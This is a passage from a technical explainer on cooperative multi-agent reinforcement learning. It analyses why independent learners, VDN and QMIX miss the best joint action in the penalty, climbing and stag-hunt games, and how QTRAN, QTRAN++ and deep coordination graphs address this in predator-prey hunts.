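| **Agent 1: C** | 0 | 0 | 5 |

The penalty game has two best joint actions, and the team pays a penalty k (zero or negative) if the agents aim for different ones:

| Penalty game | Agent 2: A | Agent 2: B | Agent 2: C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1: A** | 10 | 0 | k |
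| **Agent 1: B** | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| **Agent 1: C** | k | 0 | 10 |

Claus and Boutilier compared independent Q-learners with joint-action learners, which see the partner's actions and keep a separate value for every joint action. Both used Boltzmann exploration, which chooses an action with probability proportional to exp(value / temperature). As the temperature falls during training, choices go from almost random to almost greedy.

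In the penalty game, the chance of reaching one of the two best joint actions fell as the penalty grew, because a larger penalty lowers the average payoff of A and C. Against a partner that acts at random, A and C each average (10 + k)/3 and B averages 2/3, so B looks best once k is below −8. At k = −100, A and C average −30.

Joint-action learners had the same problem, even though they had learned the payoff of every joint action. A joint-action learner chooses an action by averaging those payoffs, weighted by how often its partner has taken each action, and the resulting averages are roughly the same as an independent learner's.

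In the climbing game, the learners began at (C, C), because C is the only action with a positive average reward against a random partner. *Independent reinforcement learners in cooperative Markov games* (Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat, 2012) gives agent 1's averages as −6.33 for A, −5.67 for B and 1.67 for C. Once agent 2 mostly chose C, agent 1 found that B earned a reward of 6, one more than C. Agent 2 then moved to B as well, for a reward of 7, and the learners stopped there. If each agent now chooses only between A and B, A is the better choice only against a partner that plays A more than 47% of the time.

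Claus and Boutilier proved that both kinds of learner end up at some equilibrium if exploration declines suitably. The proof doesn't establish which equilibrium they reach, and getting there can take a long time, because the agents move to a better reply only after new experience outweighs everything they learned before.

Matignon and colleagues tuned the exploration schedule for each game and ran 500 trials. Independent Q-learners reached the best joint action in 16% of trials in the climbing game and 97% in the penalty game with k = −100. The same three researchers had earlier reported 12% and 64% for these games in *A study of FMQ heuristic in cooperative multi-agent games*.

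The 97% depends heavily on the schedule. Each trial in a further test had 3,000 rounds, and the temperature started at 5,000 and shrank by a fixed factor after every round:

| Factor per round | Trials that reached a best joint action |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0% |
| 0.99 | 61.7% |
| 0.995 | 84% |
| 0.997 | 96.6% |
| 0.998 | 73.4% |

With a factor of 0.9, the agents stop exploring within about a hundred rounds, when B still has the best average. With 0.998, the temperature is still about 12 when the trial ends. With a factor between these, the agents have time to break the tie between A and C. If one agent chooses A slightly more often than C, the large penalty makes A clearly better than C for its partner, and the preference probably grows. The climbing game has only one best joint action, so it has no such tie.

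Independent learners can do much better if they ignore bad results that a partner may have caused. In distributed Q-learning, each agent remembers the highest reward each action has ever brought, and keeps its current choice until it finds a better one. In the climbing game these maxima are 11 for A, 7 for B and at most 6 for C, so both agents choose A. Matignon and colleagues found that this worked in every trial of both games. When they replaced the 7 in the climbing game with an equal chance of 14 or 0, success fell to 7%, because each agent remembered only the highest reward and so valued B at 14, above A's 11.

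Kapetanakis and Kudenko (2002) took a less extreme approach in *Reinforcement Learning of Coordination in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems*. Their agents also considered how often an action had brought its highest reward, and they reached the best joint action almost every time in the original games.

### Why VDN ranks actions by their averages

The two-step game showed that when all joint actions are equally common, VDN's best-fitting sum ranks an agent's actions by their row averages. When some joint actions are more common than others, it ranks the agent's actions by weighted averages, as long as the agents choose independently.

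Let p(a₂) be the probability that agent 2 takes action a₂. VDN minimises the squared difference between the reward R(a₁, a₂) and the sum Q₁(a₁) + Q₂(a₂), averaged over the joint actions. Setting the derivative with respect to Q₁(a₁) to zero gives

Q₁(a₁) = Σ p(a₂) R(a₁, a₂) − Σ p(a₂) Q₂(a₂).

The first term is the average reward of a₁ over the partner's actions. The second term is the same for all of agent 1's actions, so it doesn't affect their ranking. VDN therefore ranks an agent's actions by average reward, as an independent learner does.

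Let q be the probability that the partner chooses A.

- A pays 8q − 12(1 − q) = 20q − 12 on average.
- B and C each pay −12q on average.

A has the higher average payoff when 20q − 12 > −12q, or q > 3/8. This threshold is below one half, so A, the stag action, is the better choice against a partner that chooses it half the time. But a partner that picks one of the three actions at random chooses A only a third of the time, just below the threshold. A then averages −5.33, while the safe actions average −4.

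Removing C leaves the hunt itself unchanged but raises the random partner's probability of choosing A to 1/2. A now averages −2 and B averages −6, so VDN picks (A, A).

More generally, let the prize be R, the penalty for acting alone P, and the number of actions m, of which m − 1 are safe and pay 0. The threshold is P/(R + 2P), and a random partner exceeds it when

R > (m − 2)P.

With three actions the prize must exceed the penalty, and with four it must be more than twice as large.

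Son and colleagues trained VDN on the three-action table for 20,000 steps of fully random play. The learned values are close to the best-fitting sum:

| Joint action | True reward | Best-fitting sum | VDN after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| (A, A) | 8 | −6.22 | −5.42 |
| A with B or C | −12 | −4.89 | −4.70 to −3.87 |
| B or C for both agents | 0 | −3.56 | −3.63 to −3.02 |

The joint action with the highest reward has the lowest learned value. Agent 1's highest-valued action is C and agent 2's is B, so together they get a reward of 0. The small differences between the learned values of B and C are presumably noise, since the two actions have identical payoffs.

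Longer training at random would not fix this. VDN's squared error, as a function of the utilities, is a bowl with no separate low points in which training could stop early, and the bottom of the bowl ranks A last. (The climbing game would come out in a similar way. Under random play C has the highest average for both agents, so VDN would choose (C, C), for a reward of 5.)

A sum of utilities can still rank A first. If both agents already favour A and explore with epsilon-greedy, each chooses A with probability 1 − 2ε/3, which is above 3/8 for any ε below 15/16. VDN trained on their data would keep choosing A. Agents that favour B or C choose A with probability ε/3, which is at most 1/3, so VDN will keep choosing a safe action.

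### QMIX as a projection

QMIX has more freedom than VDN because it doesn't have to add the utilities. Rashid, Farquhar and colleagues (2020), in *Weighted QMIX*, asked whether the freedom is enough, and studied an idealised version of the method to find out. Their version alternates between two steps:

1. For every state and joint action, compute the Q-learning target.
2. Among all value tables that satisfy monotonic mixing, find one with the smallest sum of squared errors against those targets.

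The second step is the projection. It is unweighted in Rashid and colleagues' analysis, meaning that every joint action counts equally. In a one-step game, the targets are the rewards.

This set-up deliberately leaves out several practical difficulties. The projection uses every joint action, so the agents don't need to explore. The minimisation is exact, and the projection may use any monotonic function, whereas a real mixing network can represent only some of them. If the projection still picks the wrong joint action, neither more data nor longer training can fix the error.

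A projection is not always unique. Rashid and colleagues give the example of a two-action game that pays 1 when the agents match and 0 when they don't. One best fit keeps the 1 for the first matching pair and gives the other three cells their average, 1/3. The other does the same for the second matching pair. Both have a total squared error of 2/3, and in this game either one leads to a best joint action.

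They report that the projection of the table with 8, −12 and 0 has −12 in every cell that involves A and 0 everywhere else. Each agent would then prefer a safe action, and the value of (A, A) would be 20 too low. Under monotonic mixing, if each agent ranks A below B and C, then (A, A) can't have a higher value than A with B. Raising (A, A) above −12 would mean either overestimating the cells whose true value is −12 or lowering the zeros below −12, and Rashid and colleagues argue that those errors would outweigh the gain.

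### Checking the sums

The claim is easy to check because the table has only three kinds of cell: (A, A), the four where only one agent plays A, and the four where neither does.

The printed fit is wrong only at (A, A), where it has −12 instead of 8, a squared error of 20² = 400.

Suppose A is still ranked last for both agents, but its five cells are all set to their average payoff, (8 − 48)/5 = −8. The squared error at (A, A) falls from 400 to 16² = 256. The other four cells are each 4 too high, which adds 4 × 16 = 64. The total is 320, so the printed table is not the best fit even among tables that rank A last.

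The remaining possibility is to rank A first for both agents, which allows the value of (A, A) to be exactly 8. The other eight cells have to share a single value, because monotonic mixing requires A with B to be at least as good as B with B, while the true rewards have the opposite order. The best shared value is the average of their true rewards, −48/8 = −6. Each cell is then off by 6, so the total squared error is 8 × 36 = 288.

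| Values | (A, A) | A with B or C | B or C for both | Squared error | Chosen joint action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True rewards | 8 | −12 | 0 | 0 | (A, A) |
| VDN's best sum | −6.22 | −4.89 | −3.56 | 455 | Safe |
| Fit printed by Rashid and colleagues | −12 | −12 | 0 | 400 | Safe |
| Best fit with A ranked last | −8 | −8 | 0 | 320 | Safe |
| Best fit with A ranked first | 8 | −6 | −6 | 288 | (A, A) |

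The agents could also rank A differently from each other, or rank it between B and C, but the lowest error for any such ranking is about 315. The true projection is therefore the last row of the table, and it leads to the best joint action. Rashid and colleagues also prove that when the unweighted projection picks the best joint action, its value for that action is exact, as it is here.

Son and colleagues trained QMIX in the same way as VDN. It learned a value of −8.08 for all five cells involving A and values between 0.01 and 0.03 for the other four. These values almost exactly match the fit with A ranked last, which has an error of 320.

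They attribute the failure to monotonic mixing, arguing that full exploration leaves only expressive power to compare. The arithmetic doesn't support this for QMIX, because a monotonic table with the right joint action has a smaller error (288) than the one QMIX learned (320). The mixing network could very likely have represented the better table, since the two tables have the same shape, with one high value when both agents take a top-ranked action and a single lower value otherwise. QMIX ranked A at the bottom instead of the top.

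### Where gradient descent stops

QMIX trains by gradient descent, which changes the network in small steps that reduce the error. It can therefore stop at a table that no small change would improve, even when a very different table has a lower error.

The fit with A ranked last is a local minimum of the error. Its safe cells are at 0 and its other cells are at −8. A small change to these values doesn't close the gap, so both agents still rank A below B and C. This fit has the smallest error of all monotonic tables with that ranking, so any small change increases the error.

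To get from there to the better fit, at least one agent's utility for A must first equal its utility for B or C. When the two are equal, the mixing network must give both actions the same value whatever the partner does, although their true rewards are very different. Any monotonic table has an error of at least about 411 at the first such tie, so the error would have to rise from 320 to at least that level before it could fall to 288.

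It is less certain why training ended up on the wrong side of this barrier. A likely reason is that QMIX behaves much like VDN at first. If a newly initialised mixing network responds about equally to each agent's utility in every cell, the first updates move the utilities according to average reward. A's average of −5.33 is below the overall average of −4.44, while the averages for B and C are above it, so A's utility falls and the others rise. The network then adapts its shape to this ranking.

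Son and colleagues report only one table of learned values for QMIX, so their results don't show how often this happens. With a different random initialization, QMIX might rank action A highest.

### Tables on which the projection itself fails

Rashid and colleagues' general point survives the correction, because small changes to the table are enough to make the projection choose a safe action.

If the prize is lowered from 8 to 6, the fit with A ranked first still has an error of 288, because that fit matches the prize exactly whatever its size. In the fit with A ranked last, the five cells average −8.4. The error is 14.4² = 207.36 at (A, A) and 4 × 3.6² = 51.84 across the other four cells, for a total of 259.2. Ranking A last is now the better fit, so even perfect training on evenly spread data would lead to the wrong joint action.

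With the penalty at 12, the two errors are equal at a prize of just under 7. QMIX's best fit selects (A, A) above that prize, whereas VDN's does so only above 12. Monotonic mixing therefore has an advantage over a sum for prizes between these values, even though Son and colleagues' training run at a prize of 8 didn't show it.

In *Breakthrough the Suboptimal Stable Point in Value-Factorization-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2026) keep the prize and penalty but set the reward for (B, B) to 3 and for (C, C) to 5. The best fit that ranks A first now has to replace rewards of −12, 0, 3 and 5 with a single value, −5. They calculate a mean squared error of 45.56 for this fit and 36.22 for one that ranks A last. On the original table, the corresponding errors are 32 and 35.6.

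The table below repeats the calculation for several changes, each made to the original game, with all joint actions counting equally.

| Change | Error with A last | Error with A first | QMIX's best fit | VDN's best fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 320 | 288 | (A, A) | Safe |
| Prize of 6 | 259.2 | 288 | Safe | Safe |
| Prize of 13 | 500 | 288 | (A, A) | (A, A) |
| One safe action instead of two | 266.7 | 96 | (A, A) | (A, A) |
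| Three safe actions | 342.9 | 518.4 | Safe | Safe |
| Tao and colleagues' rewards of 3 and 5 | 326 | 410 | Safe | Safe |

Extra safe actions hurt both methods. VDN does worse because a random partner chooses A less often. For QMIX, each safe action adds cells in which neither agent plays A, and a fit that ranks A first gets all such cells wrong.

### How the data change the answer

So far every joint action has counted equally, but in ordinary training QMIX samples from a replay buffer, so each joint action counts in proportion to how often the agents took it. Rashid and colleagues acknowledge this but leave it out to keep their analysis simple. Tao and colleagues include it by multiplying each squared error by the probability that the agents take that joint action.

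Suppose each agent chooses A with probability q, independently of the other. The best fits of the two types have these average errors:

- A ranked last: 800q²(1 − q)/(2 − q)
- A ranked first: 288q(1 − q)²/(1 + q)

At q = 1/3 they give 35.6 and 32, the means from the unweighted case. The two are equal at about q = 0.316, and below that the fit that ranks A last is better. Random play (q = 1/3) is just above this threshold, so QMIX's projection gets the original table right by a narrow margin.

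The margin disappears as soon as the agents start to favour the safe actions, B and C. An agent that favours either one picks A with probability ε/3, which drops below 0.316 once ε is under about 0.95. In their experiments, Tao and colleagues lower ε from 1 to 0.05 over 50,000 steps, which is a typical schedule. At the end, agents that favour B or C would each choose A one time in 60. The average error would be about 0.11 with A ranked last and 4.57 with A ranked first. Ranking A last would then fit the agents' experience much better, as well as being a place where training may get stuck.

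Tao and colleagues call a joint action a stable point if, when the agents favour it and collect data accordingly, the best fit to those data favours it again. On the original table, (A, A) is a stable point for QMIX, and so are the safe pairs once epsilon is below about 0.95. All of these are also stable points for VDN when epsilon is below 15/16. With either method, the joint action the agents favour when exploration starts to decline can therefore determine which one they settle on.

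### Three causes of the same failure

An agent team that settles on B and C earns 0, whatever the reason. The calculations separate three possible causes:

- The method can't represent the rewards well enough. No sum or monotonic mixture fits this table exactly, and with a prize of 6 even QMIX's best fit to evenly spread data ranks A last.
- The data give too little weight to the best joint action. VDN needs each agent to choose A more than 3/8 of the time, and QMIX's projection needs about 0.316.
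- Gradient descent stops too early. QMIX's training on the original table ended at an error of 320, although a monotonic fit with an error of 288 would have led to (A, A).

These failures call for different remedies. A new random start might have helped QMIX on the original table, but it can't help VDN under random play, where the best-fitting sum ranks A last. Changing the weights on joint actions in the fit, as Rashid and colleagues go on to do, can move the best fit to the right joint action without changing what the mixing network can represent. Other methods remove the monotonic limit. QTRAN keeps a separate, unrestricted value for joint actions, and in Son and colleagues' test on this table it chose (A, A).

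## QTRAN on the same game and in hunts with two and four predators

VDN and QMIX use one team value function both to predict the reward and to choose actions, so it has to be simple enough for each agent to find its part of the best joint action alone. QTRAN, which Son and colleagues introduced in 2019, uses two functions. An unrestricted joint value function learns the payoffs. A sum of utilities, like VDN's, determines what the agents do, and it only has to be highest at the same joint action as the joint value function.

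### Matching the joint value at one point

Write Q(h, a) for the unrestricted joint value, where h contains every agent's history, and S(h, a) for the sum of the utilities. Let ā be the greedy joint action, in which each agent takes its highest-utility action. Training tries to find utilities and a correction V(h) such that

S(h, ā) + V(h) = Q(h, ā)

S(h, a) + V(h) ≥ Q(h, a) for every other joint action a

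If both conditions hold, ā is the best joint action according to Q:

Q(h, ā) = S(h, ā) + V(h) ≥ S(h, a) + V(h) ≥ Q(h, a)

The middle step holds because ā maximises every term of the sum. So the utilities satisfy IGM for Q, even though Q need not be additive or monotonic.

In the game with payoffs of 8, −12 and 0, utilities of 4 for A and 0 for B and C meet both conditions with V = 0. The sum is 8 for (A, A), 4 when only one agent plays A, and 0 when neither does. The 4 is well above the true reward of −12, but QTRAN allows this because, away from ā, the sum only has to be at least the true reward. VDN's squared error would penalise the gap.

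QTRAN includes the correction V because each agent sees only part of the situation. Suppose each of two agents sees its own light, which is on or off, and the best available reward is 8 when the lights match and 3 when they differ. Without V, the sum of the utilities at ā would have to be 8 in both matching cases, a total of 16, and 3 in both mismatched cases, a total of 6. But both totals add up the same four utilities, one for each agent with its light on or off, so they must be equal. V takes both agents' histories as input during training, so it can make up the difference. It doesn't depend on the actions, so it doesn't affect which ones the agents choose. Son and colleagues call V a state value, but Amato points out that its input is histories, not states. If every agent sees the full state, V can be zero.

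Son and colleagues argue that the conditions can be met whenever some set of utilities satisfies IGM. Multiplying all those utilities by the same small positive number preserves each agent's ranking of its actions, but the sum now falls only slightly when the agents move away from ā. Q falls by as much as before, so with a small enough multiplier, the sum stays above Q for every other joint action.

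Some readers take the paper to show that QTRAN can represent every value function that satisfies IGM. Amato disputes this, reading the proofs as showing only that QTRAN itself satisfies IGM. The shrinking argument seems to resolve his objection when there are finitely many histories and each has a single best joint action, but it doesn't cover ties. In the penalty game, (A, A) and (C, C) both give a reward of 10, and the conditions can hold only if each agent gives A and C the same utility. If the agents then break ties arbitrarily, they could choose different actions and receive the penalty.

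### Three losses

QMIX builds IGM into its mixing network. QTRAN only encourages it, through penalties that training tries to bring down to zero. The total loss is a weighted sum of three parts:

- The value loss, (Q(h, a) − y)², trains the joint value by Q-learning. The target is y = r + γ Q(h′, ā′), where ā′ is the greedy joint action at the next step.
- The match loss, (S(h, ā) + V(h) − Q(h, ā))², enforces the equality at the greedy joint action.
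- The bound loss, (min[S(h, a) + V(h) − Q(h, a), 0])², applies to the joint action that the agents actually took. It is zero if the sum is high enough and grows as the sum falls below Q.

Exploring agents seldom take exactly ā, so the algorithm calculates the match loss for every stored step, whatever actions the agents took. It also holds Q fixed in the match and bound losses, so these losses change only the utilities and V.

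The algorithm uses ā′ in the target because searching all joint actions for the highest Q would take too much computation. Early in training, before the two conditions hold, ā′ may not be the best joint action, and if it isn't, the target is too low.

In practice the joint value is also partly restricted. Its network shares its lower layers with the utility networks and sums the agents' hidden features before producing a value. Son and colleagues say this makes training more scalable but somewhat reduces expressive power.

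### The three-action game again

Son and colleagues trained QTRAN on the three-action table using the same fully random play as for VDN and QMIX. They left out V because this game has no hidden information.

| Joint action | True reward | Joint value Q | Sum of utilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| (A, A) | 8 | 8.00 | 8.00 |
| Only agent 1 plays A | −12 | −12.02 | 6.12 to 6.13 |
| Only agent 2 plays A | −12 | −12.00 | 1.92 to 2.10 |
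| B or C for both agents | 0 | −0.01 to 0.00 | 0.04 to 0.23 |

QTRAN's joint value is almost exactly right. The sum of the two agents' utilities matches it at (A, A) and exceeds it for every other pair of actions. Agent 1's utilities are 3.84 for A, −2.06 for B and −2.25 for C. Agent 2's are 4.16, 2.29 and 2.29. Both agents choose A, and the team earns 8.

The losses also explain why QTRAN, unlike QMIX, doesn't stay with the safe actions here. Suppose Q is already accurate and both agents favour B. The match loss brings the sum at (B, B) to 0. The bound loss is zero in the cells where one agent plays A alone, as long as the sum there is above −12. At (A, A), the sum is below 0 while Q is 8, so the bound loss raises both agents' utilities for A. No part of the loss lowers them, however often the agents have received the penalty.

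Near the end of this process, the agents' rankings may change several times before both prefer A. If agent 1 switches to A while agent 2 still prefers B, the greedy joint action is (A, B), and the match loss pulls the sum of their utilities for those actions towards −12. This lowers agent 1's utility for A, but it also lowers agent 2's utility for B, which makes A relatively more attractive to agent 2.

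This depends on how often the data include (A, A). Random play produces it one time in nine. If both agents favour B and explore with an epsilon of 0.05, they play (A, A) about once in 3,600 steps, so Q learns its value slowly and the bound loss rarely applies. Fully random play is therefore a favourable test for QTRAN.

### QTRAN-alt

Son and colleagues call the method described so far QTRAN-base. They found its bound too loose in practice, because a bad joint action can have nearly the same sum as the best one. In the table above, the sum is 6.13 for (A, B) and 8.00 for (A, A), although their true rewards differ by 20. A small error in the utilities could make a bad joint action the greedy choice.

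QTRAN-alt uses a tighter condition. For each agent and every combination of the other agents' actions, at least one of that agent's actions must make S + V equal Q exactly. With two agents, this means every row and column of the table S + V − Q must contain a zero. Son and colleagues prove that utilities meeting the looser conditions can always be adjusted to meet this one too. On the three-action table, a small adjustment is enough, lowering agent 1's utility by 0.23 for B and by 0.05 for C.

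QTRAN-base and QTRAN-alt differed more in a game with 21 actions per agent. The game has a broad peak with a payoff of 5 at (15, 5) and a narrow one with a payoff of 10 at (5, 15). Only 13 of the 441 joint actions have payoffs above 5, all near the narrow peak. After training, VDN and QMIX chose the broad peak, while both variants of QTRAN found the narrow one. But QTRAN-base's sums were only slightly below their maximum for most joint actions, whereas QTRAN-alt's separated good actions from bad ones much more clearly.

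The tighter condition requires more computation because, for each agent, the network has to estimate the joint value of every action the agent might have taken, given what the others did.

### 310 random games

The three-action table was built to make VDN and QMIX fail, so Son and colleagues also generated 310 three-by-three games with payoffs drawn at random between 0 and 1. They again trained with fully random play.

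| Result | Games |
|---|---|
| QTRAN-base, VDN and QMIX did equally well | 114 |
| QTRAN-base did better than VDN and QMIX, which tied | 177 |
| QMIX did better than VDN | 14 |
| VDN did better than QMIX | 5 |

QTRAN-base found the best joint action in all 310 games. QMIX missed it in at least 182 games (59%) and VDN in at least 191 (62%). Son and colleagues report that VDN and QMIX failed in more than half of the non-monotonic games, which is nearly the same as failing in more than half of all the games, because almost all of them are non-monotonic. If the nine payoffs are all different, only one random arrangement in 240 is monotonic, meaning that each agent ranks its actions the same way whatever its partner does.

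VDN and QMIX can miss the best joint action even outside stag hunts, since these games have no large penalty for acting alone. The results don't establish how much QMIX's failures are due to its restriction to monotonic functions and how much to training that stops at a poor solution, as happened in its run on the three-action table.

The gap between QMIX and VDN is surprisingly small. Their results differed in only 19 games, and VDN did better in five of those. QMIX estimates the value of the best joint action more accurately, which decided the result in the two-step game but doesn't help in a one-step game, where only the ranking of the actions matters.

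### Hunts on a grid

Son and colleagues then used a multi-step task, a modified predator-prey game. The predators are the learning agents, and the prey moves at random. Two predators hunt one prey on a 5 × 5 grid, or four predators hunt two prey on a 7 × 7 grid. Each predator sees the 5 × 5 area around it and can move in four directions or stay still.

A predator catches a prey by being directly beside it, horizontally or vertically, without taking a separate catch action. If two or more predators catch it at the same time, the team receives a reward of 1 and the prey reappears at a random location. If only one does, the team loses P. An episode lasts 100 steps, so a team can receive both the reward and the penalty many times.

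This makes approaching the prey risky. If one predator arrives a step before its partner, the team loses P and then earns 1. Ignoring the discount, its net reward from that hunt is 0.5 when P is 0.5, 0 when P is 1, and -0.5 when P is 1.5. At the highest penalty, the team gains from a hunt only if the predators arrive together. Keeping away from the prey always earns 0, so it corresponds to hunting hare in a stag hunt.

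Training lasted 10 million steps, with epsilon falling from 1 to 0.1 over the first 3 million.

| Penalty P | Two predators | Four predators |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | All methods learn to hunt; VDN and QMIX are slower | All methods learn to hunt; QTRAN-alt scores higher than QTRAN-base |
| 1.0 | Both QTRAN variants hunt; VDN and QMIX coordinate only to a limited degree | VDN and QMIX run from the prey; QTRAN-base takes longer than QTRAN-alt to reach a positive reward |
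| 1.5 | Same pattern as at 1.0, with a slower QTRAN-base | VDN and QMIX run from the prey; QTRAN-base never reaches a positive reward; QTRAN-alt keeps improving |

VDN and QMIX learned to hunt when the penalty was low but stopped hunting as it rose. This is consistent with relative overgeneralization, since a predator that approaches the prey while its partner is exploring will usually be alone.

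QTRAN-base also failed in the hardest case. Its reward never became positive, so the trained team did no better than predators that stayed away from the prey. The conditions that guarantee the right joint action in theory were therefore not enough once neural networks had to learn them from limited data. The hunt with four predators also had a larger grid and a second prey, so it is hard to tell how much of the difficulty came from the number of agents.

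Son and colleagues also tried Dec-HDRQN, a method without decomposition. Each agent learns alone and adjusts its values more slowly after a disappointing result than after a good one, a milder form of the optimism in distributed Q-learning. The learning rate for bad results was a fifth of the rate for good ones. With two predators and a penalty of 1, Dec-HDRQN did better than VDN and QMIX but worse than QTRAN. At a penalty of 1.5 its average reward was close to zero, and with more agents and larger penalties it fell behind VDN and QMIX.

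### Why QTRAN struggled on larger tasks

QTRAN did well in these small hunts, but later in 2019 Mahajan, Rashid and colleagues reported in *MAVEN* that it performed poorly in more complex environments, including StarCraft combat tasks. They attribute this to its use of penalties in place of exact conditions. QTRAN's guarantee requires a condition to hold for every joint action in every state. Four predators with five actions each already have 625 joint actions in each state, so enforcing every condition exactly is impractical. The match and bound losses only penalize violations, so the trained utilities can differ from the exact solution.

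QTRAN-alt did better than QTRAN-base in the four-predator hunt, but it didn't solve the problem. In a 2020 follow-up, Son and colleagues cite Mahajan and colleagues' finding that QTRAN-alt did worse than QTRAN-base on StarCraft.

The follow-up gives a more specific diagnosis, which the three-action table can illustrate. Suppose the sum starts at 20 for every joint action, well above all the payoffs. The bound loss is then zero everywhere because the sum is already high enough, so only the match loss has any effect. It lowers the sum only at the greedy joint action, after which other actions have higher utilities and become greedy. Meanwhile, most of the agents' experience contributes nothing to the utilities.

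A second problem is that QTRAN never adjusts Q to suit the sum. Even when Q fits the rewards well, the sum may be able to follow it only with large errors, and QTRAN cannot give up some accuracy in Q to reduce those errors.

Other explanations are more tentative. In *Beyond Monotonicity*, Hu, Cui and colleagues (2025) hypothesise that the added complexity makes QTRAN less robust and more sensitive to its settings. Tao and colleagues attribute its weak results to convergence on suboptimal stable points, though their detailed analysis covers other methods. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes QTRAN as more expressive than VDN and QMIX but harder to optimise.

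### QTRAN++

The 2020 follow-up by Son and colleagues introduced QTRAN++, which keeps the two-part design but changes both the losses and the networks. Write T(h, a) for the value that now takes the place of S + V. The new losses aim for the order

Q(h, ā) = T(h, ā) > T(h, a) > Q(h, a)

for every joint action a other than ā. The original losses enforced only the equality on the left and the inequality on the right. QTRAN++ adds two more comparisons, by requiring both T(h, a) and Q(h, a) to be below Q(h, ā).

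In the example where every sum starts at 20, the new loss pulls T down for every joint action the agents try, not only for the greedy one. If T(h, a) is already between Q(h, a) and Q(h, ā), the loss does not change it. If Q is at least as high for some joint action as for the greedy one, the loss trains T to equal Q there. So if a team favours B, the loss would push T directly towards 8 at (A, A).

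QTRAN++ makes three further changes:

- The match and bound losses now also train Q, so that Q and T move towards each other.
- Q becomes the sum of two mixing networks, an unrestricted one and a monotonic one. The monotonic part biases Q towards functions that the agents can maximise separately, without limiting what Q can represent.
- T uses one monotonic output per agent instead of a plain sum. In agent i's output, that agent's own utility enters with a fixed weight of 1, and a mixing network combines the others' utilities.

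The fixed weight addresses a fault in QMIX that is unrelated to penalties. Son and colleagues demonstrate this fault with a game that has two equally likely states, which the agents cannot tell apart when they act.

| Joint action | State 1 | State 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| (A, A) | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| One agent plays A, the other B | 2 | 1 | 1.5 |
| (B, B) | 0 | 2 | 1 |

The agents do best by always playing (A, A). VDN learned this because its utilities reflect the average over both states. In some runs, QMIX's mixing network gave agent 1 almost no weight in State 2 and agent 2 almost none in State 1. Agent 1 then learned only from State 1 and chose A, while agent 2 learned only from State 2 and chose B. Together they earned 1.5 on average. The random starting values determined which state had almost no weight for each agent. With QTRAN++, both agents chose A.

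In the main experiments, on StarCraft combat tasks, QTRAN++ had higher win rates overall than the other methods tested, including QMIX and the original QTRAN. Some tasks also penalised the team for damage to its own units, which made running away a safe choice like the one in the predator hunts. In the hardest of these, QMIX's agents learned to run away, while QTRAN++'s agents stayed and fought. Son and colleagues also removed the changes one at a time in three tasks. Each removal greatly reduced performance in at least one task, so the improvement doesn't come from the new losses alone.

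These results are from 2019 and 2020, and many newer methods have appeared since. Hu and colleagues and Tao and colleagues compared some of these methods with QTRAN in 2025 and 2026, and QTRAN did poorly on complex tasks. Both groups ran the original version, so their results are weak evidence of how QTRAN++ would do against the newer methods.

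## Eight predators and a penalty for catching prey alone

In Son and colleagues' hunts, a predator caught a prey by standing next to it, so it could avoid the penalty only by keeping away. *Deep Coordination Graphs* (Böhmer, Kurin and Whiteson, 2019) made catching a separate action. A predator can now wait beside a prey without penalty until a partner arrives, but both must still try to catch it at the same step.

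Eight predators hunt eight prey on a 10 × 10 grid. Each predator is a learning agent that sees the 5 × 5 area around it. It can move in four directions, stay still or try to catch a prey next to it. The prey move at random. When two predators try to catch the same prey in the same step, the team receives a reward of 10, and the prey and both predators leave the grid. When only one tries, the team receives a penalty, whose size varies between experiments. An episode ends after 200 steps or once all the predators have left.

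Each capture removes two predators, so a team can make at most four captures, for a return of 40. A team that never tries to catch anything gets 0.

### Why agents learn to avoid catching

*UneVEn* (Gupta, Mahajan and colleagues, 2020) analyses a simplified version of this hunt, with two predators already next to the prey. Let r be the reward for a capture, p the penalty, and π the probability that the partner tries to catch.

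VDN again ranks actions by their average rewards, which are rπ − p(1 − π) for trying to catch and −pπ for any other action. Ignoring later rewards, catching has the higher utility when

r > p(1/π − 2).

This is the threshold from the three-action table in another form. If the partner tries to catch the prey more than half the time, trying to catch it is better no matter how large the penalty is.

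In the eight-predator game, a predator next to a prey usually has five available actions, since the prey blocks one of its moves. A partner acting at random therefore tries to catch about one time in five, and trying to catch gives a higher average return than not trying as long as the penalty is below a third of the reward, or about 3.3. At a penalty of 2, two predators that have already met at a prey should start out learning to catch it.

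But most early attempts happen without a partner. If predators and prey are scattered at random, a predator next to a prey has a second predator beside the same prey only about 20% of the time. Under these conditions, a random attempt succeeds about 4% of the time and earns about −1.5 on average. The agents can see whether a partner is there, but an untrained network has to learn that this matters. Until it does, each failed attempt also lowers the utility of catching when a partner is present.

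Exploration also declines quickly. Böhmer and colleagues lowered the exploration rate ε from 1 to 0.05 over the first 50,000 steps and updated the networks once per episode. A partner that prefers another action still tries to catch with probability ε/5. At a penalty of 2, trying to catch is the better choice only if the partner also tries with a probability above 1/7. It therefore becomes the worse choice once ε drops below about 0.71, after some 15,000 steps, or 75 full-length episodes. By the end of the schedule, two such predators beside a prey both try to catch it once in 10,000 steps, while only one tries about once in 50.

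Böhmer and colleagues found that VDN learned the game when there was no penalty, became less reliable as the penalty grew, and failed completely at penalties of 1.5 or more. At a penalty of 2, VDN, QMIX and independent Q-learning all ended with a return of 0.

### Deep coordination graphs

Böhmer and colleagues' own method, the deep coordination graph, adds a payoff for each pair of agents to the individual utilities:

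Q(h, a) = (1/n) Σ fᵢ(aᵢ) + (1/|E|) Σ fᵢⱼ(aᵢ, aⱼ)

The first sum is over the n agents, and the second is over the |E| pairs that the graph connects. A graph with no connections gives VDN. If the graph connects all eight predators to one another, there are 28 pairs, each with a 6 × 6 table of payoffs. That makes 1,008 payoffs, compared with almost 1.7 million joint actions.

A pair's table can hold a high value for catching together and a low one for catching alone, so failed attempts no longer reduce the value of a joint catch. Because one network produces every pair's table from the two agents' histories, a capture by one pair also trains the others. A version with separate parameters for each agent and pair failed to learn the game.

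The agents can no longer choose their actions separately, because the best action for one depends on what its partners will do. They coordinate by passing messages:

1. Each agent sends every agent it is connected to one number for each action the receiver might take. The number estimates the best value the sender can contribute if the receiver takes that action.
2. The agents repeat this several times, taking the latest messages into account.
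3. Each agent picks the action with the highest total of its own utility and the incoming messages.

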